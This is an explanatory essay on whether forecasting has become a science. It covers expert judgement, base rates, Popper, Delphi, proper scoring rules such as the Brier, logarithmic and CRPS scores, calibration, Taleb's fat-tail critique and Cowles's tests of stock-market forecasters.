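# Has forecasting become a science? From expert judgement to scored and tested prediction

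## What would make forecasting a science?

Forecasting means stating what will happen before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services forecast rain, central banks forecast inflation, life insurers forecast deaths, and intelligence analysts forecast coups and wars. Some routinely compare their forecasts with what happened, but most people who forecast politics never have. Over roughly the past century, researchers have tried to change that by asking forecasters for probabilities, scoring them by fixed rules once the outcome is known, and running experiments to find out which methods reduce the error. Whether this makes forecasting a science depends on what such a science would have to achieve, and philosophers, statisticians and forecasters have given quite different answers.

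### Questions, baselines and base rates

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock, a psychologist who has tested forecasters since the 1980s, and Gardner, a journalist, compare two forecasters. Tom Friedman, a New York Times columnist, has millions of readers, and presidents listen to him, but nobody has rigorously tested his forecasts, so his admirers and critics can only trade anecdotes about the Arab Spring and Iraq. Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska, has answered about three hundred questions, such as whether any country would leave the eurozone within a year, and independent observers dated, recorded and scored each answer. Friedman has no comparable record to show whether he is the better forecaster.

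The two kinds of forecast differ in form, as the fall of Tunisia's president shows. Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled the country on 14 January 2011 after 23 years in power, four weeks after a street vendor set himself on fire. A well-informed commentator in 2010 might have called Tunisia a powder keg, pointing to unemployment and corruption. Tetlock and Gardner remark that the same commentator could have said so in any year for decades. A claim with no date cannot be proved wrong, because the event may still happen later.

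A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. For example, forecasters might have been asked, "Will Ben Ali cease to be president of Tunisia before 31 December 2011?" The rules would specify whether fleeing abroad or handing power to a deputy counted. Someone who answered 5% would have given a forecast that others could score, and it would have scored badly because Ben Ali lost office before the deadline.

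No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 1. Events given a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty, so one bad score proves little. Testers therefore need a long series of forecasts, which they grade with a scoring rule, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a number.

Researchers then compare that number with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" that a method must beat to show skill. Anyone who had answered "he stays" every year would have been right about Ben Ali for more than two decades, with no insight into Tunisia. Another common baseline is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose a historian counts a combined 1,000 years of rule by long-serving autocrats and finds that 40 of those years ended with the ruler out of office. The base rate is 4% a year, and an expert on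 Tunisia adds something only by departing from 4% in the right direction. The rate depends on which group Ben Ali is placed in, since long-serving autocrats, all heads of state, and rulers facing mass protests would give different rates. A tester who picks the baseline after seeing the outcomes can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

### Three meanings of the phrase

People who speak of a science of forecasting may mean testable forecasts, which life insurance has had for a long time. *Superforecasting* gives the example of the Kansas City Life Insurance Company, which can estimate from age, sex, income and habits how long similar people tend to live, though it does not know when a given customer will die. The company opened in 1895 and would have gone bankrupt long ago if its actuaries had forecast badly. Survival is a rough test, however, since a generous margin in the premiums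 can hide a good deal of error. Actuaries need records and outcomes for this work, but they don't need a theory of why one customer dies before another or experiments that compare ways of forecasting.

Others mean an experimental study of forecasting methods. *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) describes an early case. Experimenters took five problems from an almanac, including the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Some subjects estimated the total directly, while others estimated its components, which the experimenters then combined. In a later summary of three such studies, splitting the problem up reduced the error by 42%. The answer to the Polaroid question was already in print, so nobody was forecasting, and nobody had a theory of the film market. The experimenters still learned something about a method, but its effect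 on questions about the future needs a separate test.

In the most demanding sense, forecasting is a science when forecasters derive their predictions from a theory of the subject. Astronomers use physical laws to compute the times of sunrises and eclipses to the minute, fifty years ahead, without needing a contest between forecasting methods. However, a good theory may not let us forecast what we want to know. Physicists understand how clouds form, but they cannot predict the shape of a particular cloud, because tiny errors in measuring its starting state grow until the prediction is useless.

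### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher of science Karl Popper denied that anyone could forecast history the way astronomers forecast eclipses. He was arguing against historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws from which social scientists can predict revolutions, and his main example was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that most scientific predictions are conditional: if X takes place, Y will take place. Popper thought economists could make such predictions as well as physicists could, for instance that shortages and price controls without effective punishment will produce a black market. A prophecy, by contrast, states unconditionally that Y will take place.

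Astronomers can make unconditional predictions because they can combine their laws with a statement that the required conditions hold. They can do so far in advance only because empty space shields the solar system from outside interference and its motions repeat. Popper held that long-term prophecies follow from scientific laws only in systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and that modern society is none of these. He added that historicists mistake trends for laws, when a trend may reverse as soon as the conditions behind it change. He also argued that the course of history cannot be predicted, because the growth of knowledge shapes it and no society can know today what it will discover tomorrow.

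These arguments are strong against theory-derived forecasts of history over decades, but much weaker against forecast questions. A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance of happening in the coming year isn't claiming that a law of history exists or that the event is historically necessary. Popper himself allowed that a student of history might, to a limited degree, foresee the rise of a new tyranny by comparing it with earlier ones, and a base rate is a numerical version of that comparison. The argument from knowledge rules out stating the content of a future discovery, but a forecaster can still estimate the probability that someone will announce a malaria vaccine of a given efficacy by a given date. Some philosophers also dispute the stronger claim that laws of social development cannot exist. Hudelson, for example, argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown this.

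The philosopher Imre Lakatos questioned how much a failed prediction proves. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune where Newtonian calculations had placed it, and Popper liked to cite this as a critical test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if the telescope had shown nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet, and kept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his point as widely accepted. Political theories are far less precise than Newton's, so their defenders can explain away failures more easily. This is a reason to score hundreds of forecasts and give little weight to any single miss.

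### Experts in the inexact sciences

Popper's distinction offers little help to an official who has to make a decision within days. At the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company, such decisions concerned nuclear war. Dayé (2020), in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, recounts that the strategist Bernard Brodie, after reading about Hiroshima, reportedly told his wife that everything he had written was obsolete. Nobody had a theory of nuclear war or a series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate a base rate, so officials had only experts to rely on.

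Two RAND researchers, Helmer and Rescher (1959), gave a philosophical defence of consulting experts in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They disputed a doctrine that Hempel and Oppenheim had made influential in 1948, that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. They agreed that it holds in the exact sciences, where one calculation can explain last year's eclipse and predict next year's, but denied that it holds in the inexact ones. The RAND edition of their paper (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960) included engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences among the inexact sciences. The Tunisian revolt fits their claim. A historian can now trace the events that led from the street vendor to the president's flight, but nobody could have predicted them on the morning the revolt began.

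If prediction can be separated from explanation, a forecaster need not wait for an explanation that meets the standards of physics. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (Aligica and Herritt, 2009) reports that Helmer came to hold that prediction does not require strict derivation from laws, and that experts' local, tacit and personal knowledge is crucial to foresight. On this view, expert judgement is a legitimate instrument, provided that researchers use it systematically. RAND's best-known method for this was Delphi. Its designers sent experts a questionnaire asking when certain events would occur, averaged the replies, reported the results back and asked the experts to reconsider, expecting the estimates to converge.

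Convergence shows only that experts agree, though, and they can agree on a wrong date. The defence of expert judgement justified using experts to forecast, but it didn't establish whether they forecast well. The sharpest criticism came from within RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged that nobody use it until experiments had established its principles and methods.

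### Explaining and predicting

Statisticians have since put the split between explanation and prediction into numbers. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Many researchers assume that a model good at the first job will be good at the second. The standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error shows why it may not be:

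expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

The noise would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants the least bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error. If the noise is 4, the correct model might have no bias but a variance of 3, because it has many quantities to estimate, for a total of 7. A cruder model that leaves out a real but minor cause might have a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, for a total of 6, and so predict better despite being wrong.

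So a forecaster can have a good record without understanding the causes, and even a well-supported causal theory may not produce good forecasts. Shmueli nevertheless thinks prediction belongs in science, because it can test theories against reality and show how predictable something is. If the best available predictive model does far better than the accepted theory, the theory is missing something. If even the best model does badly, that is also a finding, since scientific knowledge includes knowing what cannot be predicted. In information systems, a field she uses as an example, the two top-rated journals published 1,072 papers between 1990 and 2006. Of these, 52 empirical papers made predictive claims, and only seven tested or modelled prediction properly.

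### Methods on trial

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, wanted every method to meet the standard Sackman had set for Delphi. He thought forecasters should choose a method because it has beaten other reasonable methods in experiments, on data not used to build it. In the mid-1990s he had 39 researchers and 123 reviewers collect such evidence, which they summarized in 139 principles for what to do under which conditions. Armstrong and Green later listed 17 methods that they judged to have met the standard. The list includes Delphi, under surveys of experts, but not unaided expert judgement, which they advise against relying on in complex, non-recurring situations.

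Under this standard, it doesn't matter where a method comes from. Extrapolating a trend is on the list because it has worked, even though Popper thought it could not ground a scientific prediction. But much depends on who judges the evidence, and Armstrong and Green excluded most of the papers they found, using criteria from their own preferred checklist. Their claim that the approved methods often cut errors by more than half compared with common practice therefore needs confirmation from researchers who use other criteria.

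In *The art and science of forecasting* (1986), Spyros Makridakis, then editor of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, judged that after decades of theoretical work, practical experience and empirical studies, the field was "entering into a stage of maturity". He added that it could mature only if researchers and practitioners first admitted its problems and then reached some form of consensus. Progress was slow by that measure. A 2001 review of 17 forecasting textbooks found that the typical one mentioned 19% of Armstrong's principles, and in 2017 Armstrong and Green still complained that most practitioners and academics ignored the evidence.

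Tetlock and Gardner compare forecasting with medicine before controlled trials. For centuries physicians judged treatments by their own experience, and medicine began to advance rapidly only when they accepted that experience was an unreliable guide and turned to scientific testing. According to a review of the book for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, randomised trials took hold in the early twentieth century and became widespread only after the Second World War. Until then, people relied on a physician's reputation instead of tests, much as they rely on a pundit's now. Tetlock and Gardner also blame governments, businesses and the public for seldom asking for evidence that the forecasts they buy are accurate.

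The comparison with medicine suits the experimental study of forecasting methods well. Trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, and a baseline forecast serves as the placebo. The comparison works less well for repeating cases. Doctors can treat thousands of patients with the same disease, but researchers cannot rerun 2011 in Tunisia, even though they can randomly assign forecasters to different methods. The goals can also differ, because patients want to get better, while people who pay for forecasts sometimes want entertainment, reassurance or arguments for a cause, which accuracy tests don't measure.

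### Four tests

Taken together, these positions suggest four things to look for in any branch of forecasting.

1. **Forecasters score their forecasts against outcomes.** This separates Flack from Friedman, and it requires questions with deadlines and written rules.
2. **The forecasts beat a stated baseline.** "No change" was right about Ben Ali for two decades, so a high share of correct answers is not enough.
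3. **The effects of methods replicate.** A method that reduced error once should do so again with other people and other questions, preferably in the hands of researchers who did not invent it.
4. **Knowledge of when and why forecasts fail accumulates.** Meteorologists know that their forecasts for tomorrow are good and those for eight days ahead are not, and they use their errors to revise their models. Elsewhere, forecasters often have only a hunch about where their limits lie.

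None of the four tests requires a forecast to follow from a theory of its subject. That requirement would accept forecasts of eclipses and tides but exclude forecasts of politics and markets before anyone had scored them. The fourth test still involves theory, because forecasters must know something about the causes to explain why they failed.

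## How is a forecast scored?

All four tests require a score, which is a number calculated from a set of forecasts and their outcomes. Meteorologists learned in 1884 that the most obvious score, the percentage of correct forecasts, can be badly misleading.

### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. He stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and counted these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996) pools the results in *The Finley Affair* as follows.

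| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published them, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That would have warned nobody, though, while Finley had forecast more than half of the tornadoes. His percentage was high mostly because nearly all the occasions had no tornado, and those were easy to forecast correctly.

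Finley's critics now had to work out what a forecaster with no skill would achieve, and give credit only for what went beyond it. Gilbert imagined someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random. By luck alone, 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8, would be hits. He subtracted these lucky hits from Finley's 28, and also from the number of occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred:

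(28 − 1.8) / (100 + 51 − 28 − 1.8) = 0.216

A perfect forecaster would score 1 on this measure and a random one would score 0 on average. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51, or 54.9%) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%), to get 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third formula and got 0.142. All three found that Finley had some skill, but they weighed false alarms differently. His 72 false alarms hardly affect Peirce's measure, because there were so many quiet occasions, but they lower Gilbert's a lot because there were so few tornadoes. Murphy notes that later researchers rediscovered some of these measures and that forecasters still use them, mostly under other names.

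Clayton, who tested forecasts made at the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, saw a flaw in Gilbert's baseline. Gilbert had taken the frequency of tornadoes from the same months that Finley was forecasting, and nobody could have known that frequency in March. Clayton thought the comparison should use earlier records. He also held that weather forecasts become valuable only once they do better than statements of well-known facts about the local climate.

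### Why vague words cannot be scored

A separate problem was that Finley had not said what probability he meant by "favourable". Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 "favourable" forecasts, so "roughly one chance in four" would have been about the right reading, and a reader who took the word to mean "almost certain" would have been badly misled.

American intelligence analysts ran into the same difficulty in March 1951, when they published an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had read the phrase to mean something much less likely.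 Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed to the wording. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20.

No attack came in 1951, so a board member who meant 20% had made a good forecast and one who meant 80% had made a bad one, even though both had signed the same sentence. If the Soviet bloc had invaded, every member could have claimed to have warned of it.

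Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take about 10. Analysts were to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted. One accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

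Friedman et al. (2018) note that some scholars and practitioners still think explicit probabilities lend subjective judgements an illusion of rigour. That may be true of a single estimate, but scoring a long series of estimates can expose the illusion. If an analyst's numbers contain no information, they will score no better than the base rate. Nobody can run this check on a phrase like "serious possibility", because it gives no number to score.

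### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was trying to stop forecasters from gaming their scores. In Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to score the squared errors. For a yes-or-no question:

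Brier score = average of (p − x)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so his results need halving to fit the 0 to 1 scale.

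The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. Her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. Any other report makes her expected score worse, so the rule is strictly proper, as defined in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Under a rule that is only proper, some dishonest reports may have an expected score as good as the honest one.

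The proof depends on squaring the error. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, examines a simpler rule in which the penalty is the absolute difference between p and x. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100% instead, she expects only 0.30. Anyone who thinks an event more likely than not therefore does best by claiming to be certain of it. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating increases her expected penalty.

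The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the lowest expected score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first among hundreds may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

Brier tried the score on ten actual rain forecasts. It rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, but choosing that number would have required knowing in advance how often it would rain. If past records had suggested 20%, forecasting that every time would have scored 0.22. The forecaster comfortably beat both baselines.

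### The logarithmic score

With the Brier score, nobody can lose more than 1 point on a question. The difference between calling an event very unlikely and calling it impossible is therefore tiny, even when the event happens. The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, makes that difference large. Written so that lower is better, it is:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

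| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But a forecaster who once says 0% about an event that then happens has an infinitely bad average, however good her other forecasts are. One can argue that this is fair, because no later success makes up for calling something impossible that then happened. However, it also means that a typing error or a careless rounding to zero can decide a whole contest. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds only one point to a total across hundreds of questions, but the extra penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 1% is also very small, so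 the choice of score matters most to people who forecast rare events.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

Many forecasts concern quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation. The forecaster can give a probability for every possible value, and the logarithmic score depends only on the probability placed on or very near the value that occurred. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a score should depend on nothing else. Atmospheric scientists disagreed, because if the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, someone who expected 20 deserves more credit than someone who expected 35.

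The continuous ranked probability score gives that credit by turning the forecast into a great many yes-or-no questions. Will the temperature be at most 15 degrees? At most 15.1? At most 15.2? The forecast implies a probability for each, and the score adds up the Brier scores over all the thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most y, x is the value that occurs, and the bracketed term is 1 when y is at or above x and 0 when it is below. The result is in the units of the forecast, here degrees.

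Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to exactly 19 and exactly 21 degrees. If the temperature is 21, her implied probability is wrong by one half over the two degrees in between, so she scores 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. A colleague who forecast only 20 scores 1, because the formula reduces to the absolute error for a single-number forecast. If the temperature is 20, he scores 0 and she again scores 0.5. Researchers can therefore use the formula to compare people who state their uncertainty with people who don't.

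### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can't see what she is doing wrong from a single average. Brier also found that, in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that put the chance at 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet occasions from dry ones to some extent, but his probabilities were too high.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to separate these two qualities. He grouped together all the forecasts that stated the same probability, and proved that:

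Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group of forecasts and how often the event happened in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the event's frequency in each group and its overall frequency, b. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the events and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them happen.

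Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions. She says 80% five times, and four of those events happen. She says 20% five times, and one happens. Her numbers match the frequencies, so her calibration error is 0. Half of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Her Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

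The skill score expresses this as the share of a baseline's error that she removed:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Answering 50% every time would have given a score of 0.25, so her skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. The next table compares her with three other people who answered the same ten questions.

| Stated probabilities for the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
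|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.27 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 | −1.08 |

The person who said 95% and 5% sorted the questions as well as she did, but overconfidence made his score 0.0225 worse. The one who always said 50% was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts didn't show which events were more likely. The last person gave high probabilities to the unlikely events and low ones to the likely events. His discrimination was still as good as hers, and anyone who noticed the pattern could make good forecasts by reversing his.

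Meteorologists tend to value discrimination more highly than calibration because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistician can always correct poor calibration afterwards, for instance by reading every "95%" as 80%, but cannot create discrimination that the forecasts lack. The correction assumes that the forecaster will keep making the same mistake, and five forecasts would be far too few to establish that.

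Finley's table shows how much correcting a forecaster's probabilities can change the score. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034. Someone who gave the base rate of 1.8% every time would have scored 0.018, so Finley did almost twice as badly as the baseline. If he had instead stated how often tornadoes occurred after each of his two forecasts, 28% and 0.85%, his Brier score would have been about 0.015 and his skill score 0.142, the number Doolittle calculated in the 1880s. Doolittle's formula is algebraically the same as this skill score, so he had in effect measured Finley's discrimination and set aside his calibration.

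Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three parts are differences between Brier scores. Calibration error is how much the forecaster's score would improve if she corrected her numbers, and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always forecasting the overall frequency. The same subtraction works for other scores, including the continuous ranked probability score.

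Siegert also discusses the main practical problem with Murphy's formula, which is that it needs repeated values, while real forecasters may say 61%, 62% and 64% on different occasions. If every forecast forms its own group, the single event in each group either happened or didn't, so any forecaster appears to discriminate perfectly. Researchers therefore pool nearby values or fit a smooth curve. The choice of method changes the split between calibration and discrimination, but not the Brier score itself.

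### Difficulty and the choice of baseline

Someone who forecasts rain in a desert where it rains on 1% of days can say 1% every day and score about 0.01. Someone who forecasts fair coin tosses cannot expect to do better than 0.25. This gap comes entirely from how uncertain the events are. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have answered exactly the same questions. When the questions differ, researchers can adjust for difficulty, as ForecastBench does to compare AI systems with people, but every adjustment rests on assumptions about how hard each question was.

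The skill score is a simple adjustment of this kind, and it depends on the baseline. Siegert compared forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 with two baselines, after removing a constant warm bias. The forecasts had an average continuous ranked probability score of 0.138 degrees. A baseline built from the overall range of past summers scored 0.215, so the forecasts had a skill of about 36%. But Europe was warming, and a baseline that took account of the previous summer scored 0.179. Against that baseline, the same forecasts had a skill of about 23%, more than a third lower. Siegert meant the example as an illustration and fitted the baselines to the same years he tested them on.

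Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate questions can rate all unskilled forecasts equally, so zero skill has no single value. For example, when events happen half the time, always saying 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while choosing between 0% and 100% by coin toss gets 0.5 on average. A forecaster who scores 0.3 does better than the coin-tosser but worse than someone who always says 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest counting forecasters as skilled only if they beat the best unskilled strategy.

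Turning a proper score into a skill score can also make it improper. If the baseline uses the frequency among the same events being forecast, each outcome affects both the forecaster's score and the baseline score it is divided by, so she may gain slightly by misreporting her beliefs. This gain shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, and it disappears if the baseline comes from earlier data, as Clayton had wanted for a different reason.

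### The costs of different errors

A fruit grower can protect a crop against frost at a cost of 10% of what a frost would destroy, so he should do it whenever the probability of frost is above 10%. If the true chance is 5% and the forecaster says 15%, he wastes money on protection. If she says 60% when the true chance is 50%, her error does him no harm, because he would protect the crop either way. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally, adding 0.01 to her expected score for each, because both are ten percentage points off.

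Another user would have a different threshold. Gneiting and Raftery describe how the Brier score amounts to an equally weighted average of the losses of users with every threshold between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits people who would act on very small probabilities. Both scores are proper, but they can rank the same two forecasters differently, so choosing between the scores requires knowing what the forecasts are for. A user who knows his costs can add up what he would have gained or lost by following each forecaster. Peirce gave a formula for this in his 1884 reply to Finley.

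### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks the problem lies in the yes-or-no question itself. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he retells the story of a trader who predicts that the market will go up while betting that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent. If there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, the market will probably go up, but someone who holds shares loses 1.1% on average. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a rise each time could earn excellent Brier scores for years and still lose money by acting on her forecasts.

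Taleb's general point is that probability and expected loss are different quantities. Let P(x) be the probability that a loss exceeds x. Then the expected loss from events above a threshold K is:

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, taken from K upwards

The product on the left counts every loss as exactly K, and the integral adds the damage beyond K. For quantities such as human height, the integral is small when K is high, because people taller than two metres are rarely much taller. For fat-tailed quantities, where a few extreme cases dominate the total, the integral can be larger than the product. Statisticians measure how fat a tail is with a tail index α, where a lower α means a fatter tail.

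Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million. If α is 3, the average loss above that threshold is $1.5 million. If α is 1.16, the average is over $7 million. Taleb matches this second value of α to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. A forecaster who says 5% for each company gets the same expected Brier score on both questions, although one company faces almost five times the expected loss. Probability and expected value can even move in opposite directions. A riskier start-up may be less likely to succeed but worth so much more if it does that its expected value rises.

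Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, applied this reasoning to the COVID-19 pandemic and criticised single-number forecasts of such events. Later criticism targeted the forecasting tournaments in which Tetlock and his colleagues had identified superforecasters, the top 2% of participants. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were not designed to measure catastrophic risks. The US intelligence community had funded them to improve analysts' answers to short-term questions, and the organisers had chosen events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

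They also argued that the two programmes complement each other. In a hypothetical example based roughly on tournament results, an official who wants to catch half of all coming events must accept false alarms on 31% of non-events with ordinary forecasters, but only 16% with superforecasters. To catch 84% of events, the official must accept false alarms on 67% of non-events with ordinary forecasters and 50% with superforecasters. Better forecasters reduce the false alarms needed to catch a given share of events, but the official decides how many to accept to avoid missing a catastrophe. According to Tetlock and colleagues, people who urge precaution also need probabilities, because governments cannot prepare for every disaster that someone can imagine.

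In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the truce. They wrote that skill at predicting an event's probability "provides no information" about the expected loss when tails are fat, and asked what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. They added that words such as "war" do not define an event, since a war may kill two hundred people or a million.

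The probability of crossing a threshold does give some information about the expected loss, which equals that probability multiplied by the average loss beyond the threshold. A justified revision from 1% to 10% therefore raises the expected loss tenfold if that average stays the same. Forecasters can also define "war" by a number of deaths and give probabilities for several thresholds, much as the continuous ranked probability score is used to assess temperature forecasts across thresholds. But Taleb is right that a good Brier score on one threshold is no evidence that a forecaster knows how severe events beyond it will be, and for the worst disasters most of the uncertainty may be about that severity.

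Tetlock and colleagues accept that such risks need other tools. They propose asking forecasters for whole probability distributions and using scores such as the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises missing a very unlikely event. This helps only if there are enough outcomes to score. Taleb and his co-authors put the tail index of wars and pandemics below 1, which implies an infinite average. The continuous ranked probability score is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite average. In his section on fat tails in the review *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo, who has often worked with Taleb, calls quantities with a tail index of 1 or less unpredictable. He says that between 1 and 2, forecasters often need more observations than exist. Tetlock and colleagues admit that it might take centuries to learn who is well calibrated on the rarest events. They expect the benefit of selecting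 and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the effort stops being worthwhile.

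## Do experts forecast better than simple rules?

Gilbert's complaint about Finley, that someone with no skill could have matched his record, applies to experts in any field. Few experts outside meteorology had to answer it before the 1930s. When researchers began to compare investment advisers, psychiatrists and political scientists with simple rules, the experts usually did no better and often did worse.

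### Cowles and the stock market

Alfred Cowles ran an investment forecasting service in Colorado Springs. Kapuria-Foreman writes in *The Cowles Commission* that he closed it after the crash of 1929, disappointed that so many market forecasts had failed, mostly because they were too optimistic. He then tried to find out whether any forecaster had real skill. The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, quotes his hope that finding such people "might lead to the identification of economic theories or statistical practices" that worked.

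Cowles (1933) tested two kinds of forecast in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* The first was the choice of individual shares. Cowles took about 7,500 recommendations that 16 financial services had made between January 1928 and July 1932, and the shares that 20 fire insurance companies had picked for their own portfolios, and compared both sets of choices with the average share. The second was the direction of the whole market, which 24 financial publications had tried to forecast over much the same period. He drew cards at random to make up 24 imaginary forecasting records, which showed what publications with no skill would have achieved.

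Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reproduces Cowles's conclusions. The services' recommendations did 1.43% a year worse than the average share, and the insurers' choices did 1.20% worse. The publications did 4% a year worse than the average of the random records. A few publications had good records, but in any group of 24 forecasters, some will look good by luck. If 24 people each toss a coin ten times, one or two will probably get eight or more heads. Cowles found that the best publications did little or no better than the luckiest guessers would, and that the worst did worse than bad luck could easily explain.

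*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) extended this short test of four and a half years for 11 of the forecasters, seven of them to fifteen and a half years. Many forecasts were so vague that the forecasters could later have disputed any reading of them, so Cowles had two people independently grade how optimistic each one was. He assumed that an investor would hold only shares after a fully optimistic forecast, no shares after a fully pessimistic one, and half shares and half cash after a doubtful one. The baseline was to keep half the money in shares all the time. The 11 forecasters beat it by an average of 0.2% a year. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were optimistic and 1,085 pessimistic, although the market was in decline for more than half of the period. Cowles suspected that readers preferred good news and that a gloomy forecaster could not have stayed in business.

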